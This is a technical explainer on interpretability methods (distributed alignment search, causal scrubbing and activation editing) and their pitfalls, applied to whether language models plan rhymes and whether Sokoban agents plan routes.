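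h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. It is right on all four inputs.

Suppose the hypothesis is that h₁ holds the first input, with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Swapping the first input should turn the base into (1, 1), for which the high-level model outputs "yes". But replacing the base's h₁ with the source's gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs "no". The hypothesis fails because the network rotates its inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains some of both. If the experimenter rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and then rotates them forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the output is "yes". The network therefore encodes the first input along a direction that involves both neurons.

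Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. Let h_b and h_s be the vectors at the site in the base and source runs, each with d entries. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles and whose inverse is its transpose Rᵀ. The swap has three steps:

1. Rotate both vectors: y_b = R h_b and y_s = R h_s.
2. Replace the first k coordinates of y_b with those of y_s, and call the result y′.
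3. Rotate back: h′ = Rᵀ y′.

If V contains the first k rows of R, these steps reduce to

h′ = h_b + VᵀV(h_s − h_b).

The intervention replaces the base vector's component in a k-dimensional subspace with the source's component and leaves the rest of the base vector unchanged. With k = d, this is ordinary patching of the whole vector. With k = 1, V is a single unit vector v, and h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v.

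The high-level model supplies the training labels. For each pair, it computes the counterfactual output y*, which is what the network should produce after the swap if the hypothesis is right. Gradient descent then adjusts R to reduce the average of

loss = −log p(y* | base input, site set to h′),

while the network's own weights stay fixed. A probe learns a direction from which one can read the variable. DAS learns one through which a swap changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. The researcher still has to choose the site and k, and usually repeats the search over several of each.

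To use DAS on the couplet, a researcher would need many pairs of first lines that lead the model to different last words, with the source's last word as the label. Ma and Rui's five pairs would be far too few, because a single direction in the residual stream of Gemma-3-27B has 5,375 adjustable parameters and a 100-dimensional subspace has about 528,000. Training on the last word alone would test only forward planning. A test of backward planning needs a high-level model that also predicts something about the middle words.

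### What researchers have found with DAS

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two and the last two both match or both differ. (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, and (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, one for each pair. DAS found these in the first hidden layer with an IIA of 100 per cent, whereas a search through groups of neurons reached only 60 per cent. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance, which is 50 per cent. These figures are the best of three training runs, measured on the training pairs.

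They then tested whether the subspace for "the first two match" actually stored the objects' identities, from which later layers could work out the match. They kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the subspace to find the first object's identity. The second rotation reached only 51 per cent, so the network seems to represent the match itself.

The same check overturned their second result. They trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as "someone in a taxi" implies "someone in a car". DAS found a subspace that appeared to represent the relation between the two words, again with an IIA of 100 per cent. But a second rotation split this subspace into the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 98 per cent. The subspace therefore stored the two words, from which later layers could derive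 the relation, rather than the relation itself.

A supposed plan could have the same flaw. Suppose a swap between two first lines that both end in "fright" changes the model's rhyming word from "night" to "light". The site could still hold only the rhyme and the subject of the line, from which the model chooses "light" when it reaches the end of the next line. Both explanations predict the same output for every such swap, because the rhyme and subject determine the plan. Using a second rotation to look for the subject inside the "plan" subspace would help to distinguish the two explanations.

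DAS also requires researchers to choose k before they know how many dimensions the variable occupies. Boundless DAS instead learns the boundary of the subspace together with the rotation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced it and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with billions of parameters, far larger than the networks in the first DAS experiments. Alpaca solved a simple numerical reasoning problem in a way that matched an interpretable causal model, and the alignments held up when the researchers changed the inputs and instructions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, report an IIA of around 85 per cent, even outside the training domain. These results showed that the method could work in large models, though Alpaca is now an old one.

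None of these experiments tests a plan or a goal, and a brief search found no study that applies DAS to either. The obstacle may be the high-level model. Equality and word relations have agreed definitions, so the researcher always knows the counterfactual label. For a couplet, the researcher has to infer the planned word from what the model later writes, and two samples from the same prompt can end differently.

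### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a learned direction can pass the swap test at a site the network doesn't use. Their simplest example has one input x, three hidden neurons h₁, h₂ and h₃ with the values x, 0 and x, and the output 2h₂ + h₃. The output equals x, and all of the information flows through h₃. The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output. Makelov and colleagues call the second neuron dormant because it could affect the output but is always 0.

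Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Swapping h₃ correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, (1, 1, 0)/√2, makes the hidden values (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second swap takes the difference between the inputs on the disconnected neuron and adds half of it to the dormant one, so it produces the correct output through a pathway that is normally inactive.

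Such combinations are easy to find in a transformer's MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on later computation. Many of these dimensions can still vary with the input and serve as h₁.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the sentences about John and Mary, where the steering heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 small pass on the position of the repeated name. They used DAS to find a single direction for this position, once in the residual stream after layer 8 and once among the hidden neurons of the layer-8 MLP, which contributes little to the task. The base and source sentences differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, with the IIA in brackets. A reduction above 100 per cent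 means the model now prefers the wrong name on average, as expected under the hypothesis.

| What the experimenters swapped | Residual stream | Layer-8 MLP |
|---|---|---|
| The whole site | 124% (55%) | −8% (0%) |
| The direction from DAS | 141% (75%) | 47% (4%) |
| Only the part of that direction that later components read | 128% (63%) | 14% (0.2%) |

In the residual stream, the three swaps have similar effects. In the MLP, swapping along the direction DAS finds has an effect that swapping the whole site does not, and most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect, so the result can't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

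Wu and colleagues, who include the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They repeated the experiment and got an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. They say they would read 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. They think the logit measure overstates the MLP's importance. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure on the grounds that several components often share a signal. Three components that each removed half of the logit difference would together reverse the answer, though none could alone.

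Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts only outputs that flip, so it can hide the partial contribution of a single attention head. When Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each head in layer 8 separately, every head scored 0 per cent. The two most important heads together stayed below 20 per cent, and accuracy approached its full value only when almost all the heads were included. Ma and Rui's count of rhymes may have hidden single-head contributions in the same way.

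The more basic disagreement is about the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues point out that a genuine direction can have one too, because a layer's activity need not line up with the directions that affect later layers. They apply the test to h₃ in the toy network. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that part alone changes the output from 1 to only 1.8. The test would therefore reject h₃, even though it is the only direction that everyone accepts.

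This counterexample is weaker than it looks because its vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of about 0.45, whereas a swap along a direction uses a unit vector. With a unit vector, the output reaches 5 and h₃ passes the test. But the direction that Makelov and colleagues built to be illusory also passes, because a network with a single output has only one direction to read. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test is reliable in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

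Makelov and colleagues concede that their evidence also fits another interpretation, in which the MLP contains two meaningful subspaces that normally cancel out and the swap changes only one of them. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect persists with random weights and partly because they expect similar directions in any MLP that lies between two communicating components. It would be odd if all of those MLPs took part in the task through subspaces that cancel out.

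Someone editing the network can use this evidence without settling the terminology. Intervening on the MLP direction gives some control over the output, but only by pushing activations outside their normal range, and it does not show where the network stores the information. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream, because everything that earlier layers pass on at a position must pass through it.

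That advice is less reassuring for couplets, because the residual stream at one position is a bottleneck for that position only. In Qwen3-32B, rhyme information can be read at the line break, but the model apparently doesn't use it. DAS could combine that information with another direction that doesn't normally vary but would affect later heads if it did. Swapping the whole vector at the line break has almost no effect, so a high score for a learned subspace there would be suspect.

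Makelov and colleagues also compared the residual-stream direction from DAS with one they calculated without DAS, the direction that most strongly affects the attention of the heads that copy the name. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence that the copying heads read the direction DAS found. This check isn't possible yet in Gemma-3-27B, because nobody has identified the heads that read the rhyme from the line break.

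### Maps that can match any algorithm

A rotation can only combine the numbers at a site linearly. The definition of causal abstraction does not require this, and any reversible map would do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

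- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some activation exists that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give every variable some of its own.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If an activation identifies the input exactly, a sufficiently complex map can calculate from it whatever value the algorithm's variable would have, even if the network never computes that value. After the swap, the map can convert the result into an activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map, rather than the network, then implements the algorithm. For example, if the vector at the line break identifies the first line, a complex enough map could compute "night" from that vector, and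 the test would falsely indicate a plan in a model that improvises.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using a reversible neural network in place of the rotation. On the task with four objects, rotations gave a good match to the algorithm in the early layers and a much worse one in the third. With the non-linear map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so the method could no longer show where the algorithm's variables were. The match exceeded 80 per cent even in a network with random weights.

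They repeated the experiment with sentences like those about John and Mary and four Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learn the task, but all four matched the algorithm perfectly with their random initial weights. The theorem does not cover these untrained models because they don't solve the task, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

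This does not discredit DAS, for two main reasons. First, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the new names.

The other is that the original method uses rotations, which behaved much better. The largest Pythia model begins to do the task at around training step 3,000. The most complex map scored nearly 100 per cent both before and after that point, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards the linear view, but they can't justify the intuition formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task too.

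A linear search is enough only if the network stores the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. The clearest non-linear example it mentions comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite several papers as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. The lack of a known case in large language models is modest evidence against non-linear storage, because most causal searches have used linear tools and would have missed one.

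The best available evidence suggests that plans are encoded as linear directions, at least in Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues redirected their agent by adding vectors from linear probes. If a DAS search fails, the network may still encode a plan in some other form. Trying more flexible maps until the search succeeds would not show that it does, because Sutter and colleagues have shown that such a search can succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

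### Controls for a search that can create its own match

Even a linear search has thousands of parameters and can fit its training pairs by accident. Wu and colleagues raise this criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. A direction that makes the model output "Rome" in that case may have nothing to do with locations, because it fits a trivial high-level model that always returns the source's answer.

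It is therefore essential to test on new pairs that differ substantially from the training pairs. In the experiment on names, Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with different names, objects, places and templates, and the MLP direction still had its effect. Held-out pairs can expose a direction that has memorised its training data, but they can't expose a dormant pathway, which may work just as well on new inputs. For couplets, the equivalent test would use first lines with new subjects and rhyme families that did not occur in training.

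Networks with random weights provide a different control. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks for the task with four objects, whose input has 16 numbers. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, because a large random network has more accidental structure for DAS to exploit. The control network should therefore be as wide as the one under study, since failure on a small random network is little evidence that DAS would also fail on a random network with a residual stream as wide as Gemma-3-27B's.

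The choice of which weights to randomise also matters, because a false plan site could pass a test that randomises the whole network but fail one that randomises a single component. Randomising the whole network tests whether the match depends on training at all. When only one component is randomised, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP, the rest of the trained network still supplies information and responds to changes, so the test shows whether the match depends on what that component has learned.

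Limiting the size of the subspace makes accidental matches less likely and the result more useful to someone who wants to edit only the plan. In the four-object network with 16 hidden neurons, one dimension per variable gave a score of 88 per cent, two gave 97 and eight gave 100. This rapid rise suggests a compact variable, and the full curve is more informative than the best score alone.

The right number of dimensions to allow depends on the variable. The position of a name has two values, so one direction can be enough, but a planned word has many possible values. Even the averages that Ma and Rui computed for ten rhyme families can differ along as many as nine independent directions, and single words within a family would probably need more. A small subspace can still exploit a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues found one with a single direction, and allowing 100 dimensions made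 the effect only slightly stronger.

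## Causal scrubbing: testing the whole hypothesis

DAS tests one variable at one site. A full explanation of the couplet has more parts: which heads bring the rhyme to the line break, what the line break then contains, and which later words depend on it. Each part can pass its own test even if the explanation as a whole is wrong, so causal scrubbing tests all the parts together. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that any explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. If the line break matters only because it carries the rhyme, we should be able to swap its activations between two first lines that rhyme with each other. Causal scrubbing makes many such swaps in a single run and measures whether the network still performs as well.

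### From an explanation to a list of permitted swaps

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts:

- **G** is the network, written as a graph of components. Researchers may rewrite it, for instance by splitting a head's output into one subspace and the remainder, as long as it still computes the same result for every input.
- **I** is the interpretation, a graph whose nodes compute things people understand, such as a rhyme family.
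- **c** is the correspondence, which pairs each node of I with its own node in G. If one node of I feeds another, their partners in G must be connected in the same way.

The test depends only on which inputs give a node of I the same value. The correspondence does not specify how an activation encodes that value.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether at least one of them is, and C doesn't matter. On the input (5, 6, 7), an experimenter may therefore replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. The experimenter may also replace C's activation with one from any input.

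Resampling ablation replaces an activation with the one from another randomly drawn input. Chan and colleagues prefer it to inserting zeros or averages because it preserves the normal range and variation of the activations and removes only their connection to the current input. In their example, a network trained with dropout normally uses modules M1 and M2 but switches to M3 when M2 outputs zero. If M2's average activation is zero, inserting either zeros or the average would trigger the switch to M3 and make M2 look irrelevant. Activations from another input would instead give the network wrong information, and the resulting drop in performance would show that M2 matters.

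### The algorithm and its score

The algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random. Its correct answer will be used to score the run.
2. Look at each component that feeds the output.
3. If the component has a partner in I, draw a random input that gives this partner the same value as the reference does. This input becomes the reference for everything that feeds the component, and the procedure repeats from there.
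4. If it has no partner, use its activation on an unrestricted random input. Components without partners that feed the same node share one random input.
5. When every branch has reached the network's inputs, compute the output from these pieces and record the loss, a measure of error.
6. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the losses.

In the small network, the reference (5, 6, 7) makes D true. The algorithm might draw (1, 9, 2) for D, which also makes D true. On this new reference, A is false and B is true, so the algorithm might draw (2, 5, 8) for A and (0, 4, 4) for B. C could come from (7, 7, 1). None of the original numbers remains in the computation, but if the hypothesis is right, the output should still be the same as for (5, 6, 7).

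As in path patching, each path through the network has its own copy of the input, so one run can mix many inputs. The score is

loss recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random).

Here, L_model is the loss of the unaltered network and L_scrubbed is the loss after all the swaps. Chan and colleagues compute L_random by shuffling the correct answers among the network's outputs. A score of 100 per cent means that the swaps left the average loss unchanged. Scores can be negative or exceed 100 per cent.

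### Balanced parentheses

Chan and colleagues first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that judges whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. Based on earlier work, they believed that the model ran two tests. The count test checks whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. The horizon test checks that, reading from right to left, opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones. They thought that two heads passed on the result of the count test and a third head passed on the result of the horizon test.

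| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads carry the two tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first parenthesis is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, with details of how the network computes both tests | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Adding the check on the first parenthesis improved the explanation, but Chan and colleagues note that no one could have told from the original score of 88 per cent that the check was missing. The two versions of the count test agree on most sequences, so a slightly wrong label has little effect on the score. Adding detail then lowered the score because small errors at each stage accumulated.

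The percentages of loss recovered overstate how much the hypotheses explain. About 26 per cent of the sequences were balanced, so a predictor that always gave a 26 per cent chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57 and recover 87 per cent of the loss without explaining anything. The detailed hypothesis scores lower because the scrubbed network sometimes assigns high probability to the wrong answer. The scrubbed network is still 82 per cent accurate, compared with 74 per cent for always answering "unbalanced", so the hypothesis captures part of the mechanism. Chan and colleagues say that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

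### Induction heads, part by part and all at once

The second application was to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a two-layer language model. In the standard explanation, the heads' queries and values depend only on the token at the relevant position, and their keys depend only on an earlier head that looks one token back. Chan and colleagues selected tokens for which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these tokens was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text, so the hypothesis had to explain a difference of 0.053.

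They tested each part by feeding the unrelated text into everything that should not matter. This recovered 90 per cent of the difference for the claim about values, 79 per cent for keys and 51 per cent for queries. Testing all three together recovered 35 per cent. A researcher who had tested only the values and keys might have thought the explanation was nearly complete.

The researchers then allowed all the early heads to contribute through their average attention to nearby tokens, which raised the joint score to 62 per cent. Including the last three tokens instead of one or two raised it to 76. Leaving four of the early heads unaltered raised it to 91, but this version explains less because it leaves out how those heads work. More specific versions reached 86 and 89 per cent. The method worked well for finding gaps in the explanation, but the researchers had to work out each improvement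 themselves.

### Scrubbing the line break

A simple hypothesis about the couplet is that only the rhyme family of the state at the line break matters. This hypothesis allows an experimenter to replace that state with the one from any first line in the same family. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," the replacement could come from a rhyming line about a kite.

The behaviour to preserve could be the model's own second line. The loss is then the negative log-probability that the altered model assigns to the line the unaltered model wrote. The figures below are illustrative and describe two imaginary models. Brackets show the loss recovered, with a swap from any first line as the random baseline.

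| Source of the line-break state | Loss, model A | Loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| The same first line (no swap) | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Any other first line | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| A first line with the same rhyme | 12.4 (95%) | 17.0 (38%) |
| A first line after which the model chose the same last word | 12.3 (96%) | 12.8 (90%) |

The rhyme hypothesis passes in model A. An editor could use this site to change the rhyme family, but could not expect to replace "night" with "light", because the state contains little that distinguishes the two words. The hypothesis fails in model B because something else in the state, besides the rhyme, affects the second line. Swapping the whole state would change both, so the editor needs a better description of the site before choosing what to alter.

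The last row suggests that the missing information in model B is the planned word. But first lines that lead to "night" may also have similar subjects. The experimenter should repeat the test with source lines that lead to the same word from different subjects. If the score stays high, a plan for the word becomes a much better explanation.

The result also depends on the behaviour the experimenter chooses to preserve. If the experimenter measured only whether the second line rhymes, as in Ma and Rui's experiments, the rhyme hypothesis could pass in both models, because a swap that turned "night" into "light" would not count as damage. Testing for a planned word requires a measure that changes when the word does.

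The second row of the table needs checking first. In Qwen3-32B, patching the line break barely changed the rhyme, so even an unrestricted swap would have little effect on that measure. The denominator of the score would be close to zero, and almost any description of the site would seem to pass.

A test of the whole route would combine several first lines in one run. In Gemma-3-27B, the five heads that bring the rhyme to the line break would receive a first line from the right rhyme family, while the other heads there would receive an unrelated line. Later words would still depend on the subject, so their direct input from the first line could come from a line with the same subject but a different rhyme. If the second line still rhymed as it normally does, the route through the five heads would be enough to explain the rhyme.

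Ma and Rui's patch across all layers at the line break was a rough version of this test. It worked in about two thirds of the lines, which strongly supports the route, but the other lines still need explaining. In those, the model may have taken the rhyme directly from the first line, or the conflict between the two rhymes may have prevented either from appearing.

### A network that works backwards from its goal

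The published application of causal scrubbing closest to planning is a study of path-finding, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024). They trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. The model receives the connections of a 16-node tree, a goal at the end of one branch, and the root, and must write the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the whole path in 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new ones.

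Finding the path is easier from the goal than from the root, because every node has only one parent but can have two children, only one of which leads to the goal. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), a later theoretical paper on the same task, bases its analysis on this difference. It studies one-layer transformers that write out the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues' network has to do the backward search internally.

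In their account, the head in the first layer copies each parent to the position of its child, so that position holds both nodes. The goal also reaches the position where the network is about to write the next node. Each later head can then find the parent of the node reached so far and add it to that position, climbing one level per layer. Suppose the path is R, P, Q, G, and the network is at R. The network starts from G, finds Q in the second layer and P in the third, and writes P.

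Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with causal scrubbing. Under their hypothesis, the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 steps above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that position, however much they differ elsewhere. For paths of up to five steps, these swaps preserved close to 100 per cent of the network's performance. They used the same formula as Chan and colleagues, but their random baseline was the loss of a model that gives every answer the same probability.

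On longer paths, the swaps still did little harm in the first four layers, but in the last two they made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. There, the two heads also identified the children of the current node and favoured those that were not dead ends. Probes at the final position recovered the children and the dead ends with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) of 98 and 96. The failed swaps show that the test could reject the hypothesis, and for which inputs.

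The network also stores pieces of the path at positions, such as commas, whose own tokens it no longer needs. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. They recovered the pieces with a probe, which had an F1 score of 93. To check whether the network uses the pieces, they replaced the activations at those positions after layer 4 with activations from another tree. This had no effect for paths of up to four steps, very little at five, and a large effect on longer paths. The network therefore appears to search from several nodes in parallel and join the results when the goal is too far to reach in one climb.

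This is good evidence that a representation of a later step, Q, helps determine the present one, P, as backward planning requires. It is less clear that the same representation later causes the network to write Q. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the network as copying the goal to each new position and starting the climb again, so an edit to Q while the network is choosing P might have to be repeated at the next step.

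The test published by Brinkmann and colleagues has two limitations. They describe swapping the output of one head at a time, but the induction results show that parts can pass separately and fail together. They also analysed only prompts that list the connections from the ends of the branches up to the root, although the training lists were in random order. Their claim that a successful test demonstrates that an activation corresponds to a particular variable in a causal model is too strong, because a head that contributed nothing on short paths would also pass. Swapping in outputs from trees with a different node in that place would rule this out and show whether the network's next step changes as predicted.

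### Scrubbing compared with interchange interventions

Unlike an interchange intervention, causal scrubbing makes only swaps that leave every value in the interpretation unchanged, so the predicted result is always no loss of performance. The two tests are complementary for an editor because scrubbing can show that nothing else at a site matters, while an interchange intervention is needed to show that changing the variable changes the behaviour.

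*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Causal scrubbing is stricter in that it uses separate copies of the input, which let it mix more sources than an ordinary interchange intervention can. But it compares average performance, which is more lenient than comparing the outputs of each run, as interchange interventions usually do. Both can accept an interpretation with invented steps if those steps don't affect the final output. Scrubbing can also take much longer, since the number of paths through a graph can grow exponentially with its size.

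### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

A vague hypothesis can score well under causal scrubbing because it permits few swaps. If every node of the interpretation holds the complete input, no two different inputs are interchangeable, so the algorithm can't make any real swaps and the score is 100 per cent. A high score therefore means little unless the hypothesis permits many swaps that could have hurt the model's performance. For example, the hypothesis that the state at the line break depends on the first line would pass in every model, but wouldn't help anyone edit one. Chan and colleagues prefer more specific hypotheses, but have no settled way of rewarding them.

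Causal scrubbing can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose an induction head adds 10 to the right token's logit, another head subtracts 3, and the remaining components add 3. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head predicts the correct total of 10 but omits two mechanisms. Chan and colleagues don't expect exact cancellation to be common, but they warn that it could happen if researchers keep adding helpful components to the hypothesis until the score looks right.

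Resampling can also weaken a signal that the hypothesis has missed. In the parentheses network, Chan and colleagues split the inputs to the horizon head into several parts and drew each from a different sequence. This made the hypothesis more specific, yet the score rose from 77 to 84 per cent. Some inputs still carried evidence of imbalance that the hypothesis ignored, and mixing the parts diluted that evidence. Chan and colleagues concluded that the improvement was not legitimate.

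Chan and colleagues construct a game in which a model has to guess a bit it cannot calculate. In easy rounds, it gains 2 points if right and loses 1 if wrong. In hard rounds, it gains 10 if right and loses 20 if wrong. It can also answer "I don't know" for 0 points. The best strategy is to guess in easy rounds and decline in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round.

Now suppose the interpretation falsely assigns the correct answer to every hard round, and the model's own guess to every easy one. Scrubbing a hard round replaces it half the time with an easy round in which the model guesses that answer. The scrubbed model therefore gets half the hard rounds right and none wrong. Its average rises to about 2.6 points, although the model itself has not improved. A score that far above the original would look suspicious, but a smaller increase from the same source could hide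 an error elsewhere. Grouping first lines by the last word the model wrote carries some of this risk, because the groups already contain information about the output.

**Different algorithms with the same values.** Two interpretations permit the same swaps if their nodes sort the inputs into the same groups. For example, the model might choose "night" because it is the most common rhyme in one interpretation, and because it compares "night" with "light" and prefers "night" in the other. If both interpretations always produce the same word and neither includes the comparison as a separate node, scrubbing can't distinguish them. A scrubbing result is therefore enough for replacing the word, but not for changing how the model chooses it.

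A high average score can hide failures on some inputs. The first hypothesis about parentheses recovered 88 per cent of the loss overall, but the scrubbed network's loss was 1.31 on balanced sequences and only 0.25 on unbalanced ones. The problem is worse with rarer cases. If a model follows a different plan on 2 per cent of prompts, an explanation that fails completely on those prompts but works perfectly on the rest could still recover about 98 per cent. Researchers looking for a secret goal would be most interested in the prompts where the explanation fails. They should report the score for each type of prompt and separately test cases where they suspect a different plan.

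In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tried the method on artificial graphs whose true mechanisms they knew. It identified true hypotheses accurately and could measure how wrong a false one was, but they also found limitations. The results support using causal scrubbing to compare reasonable explanations, which is less demanding than ruling out every false one.

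Chan and colleagues propose adding an adversary who tries to change the score by adding details to the hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the adversary's version permit it. For the parentheses network, the adversary could require all parts of an input to come from the same sequence, which would return the score to 77 per cent. The proposal doesn't yet work when the two versions divide the network into components in incompatible ways. Chan and colleagues also recommend testing an explanation by using it to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs or to construct inputs that make the network fail.

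## Editing the candidate and checking that the plan has changed

Unlike causal scrubbing, an edit deliberately changes a value in the explanation. Changing a plan should redirect the whole course of action, while changing an output signal should directly alter only one step. An edit therefore tests the explanation only if the experimenter records the network's later actions as well as the first change.

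### Forcing a Sokoban agent onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues built Sokoban levels with two solutions, a short one that their agent normally chooses and a longer one. In the first type of level, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either of two paths. In the second type, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either of two routes. They rotated and reflected 25 designs to make 200 levels of each type.

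The edit reuses the vectors that their probes had learned. A probe gives each label k, such as "never" or "down", the score w_k · g, where g is the list of 32 numbers at one square in one layer and w_k is the vector for that label. The edit adds the vector to the square:

g′ = g + w_k.

This raises the score for label k by w_k · w_k, the squared length of the vector. Bush and colleagues added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to the square where the long route begins. They repeated the first edit at every step, and the second until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. The table shows how often, in per cent, the agent then solved the level by the long route, averaged over five sets of trained or random vectors.

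| Layer edited | Walking route, trained | Walking route, random | Box route, trained | Box route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The box routes in layer 3 provide the strongest evidence, because random vectors almost never worked there. In layer 1, trained vectors beat random ones by only 25 percentage points. On the walking routes, the success rate of random vectors varied widely. In layer 3 it averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points, so at least one of the five random sets must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels. Random vectors can apparently push the agent off the short path, and each level then has only one other route. The high success rates on walking routes are therefore partly due to the design of the levels.

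Bush and colleagues also used their probes to read the plan after four steps, with and without the edit. In their examples, the edit moves the decoded plan to the long route. This is automatic on the edited squares, because adding w_k raises the score that the probe reads. The unedited squares further along the long route are more informative. If their labels also change, the agent has computed the rest of the route itself, as it should if the edit changed its plan rather than a single move.

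The "never" edit could also work by making the short route look blocked. Inside the network, a label that means the agent will not use a square may have much the same effect as one that means it can't. The edit would then have changed the agent's representation of the board, and the agent would have made a new plan in its normal way. Bush and colleagues report further edits that pushed the agent towards the best solution in levels it normally fails, and they take these as support for their account. Damage or a false obstacle would be less likely to help the agent solve such levels.

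The agent also revises its plan as it runs. Bush and colleagues held it still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded labels then predicted its later behavior more accurately. Such revision could overwrite an edit made only once. Repeating the "never" edit at every step prevents this, but then the agent never had to keep to the long route without the edit.

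### The easiest channels to edit hold the next move

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a separately trained network with the same architecture. Instead of training probes, they inspected all 96 of its channels, 32 in each layer, and found 59 that describe routes, which they call path channels. Twenty of these follow boxes, ten follow the agent, and 29 combine several directions. A high value at one square of a "box right" channel means a box on that square will be pushed right. Of the other 37 channels, eight hold the next move, eight mostly mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 have no clear label.

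To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current image. The channel could still respond to the board but carried nothing over from earlier steps. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels this way cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing the memory of a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

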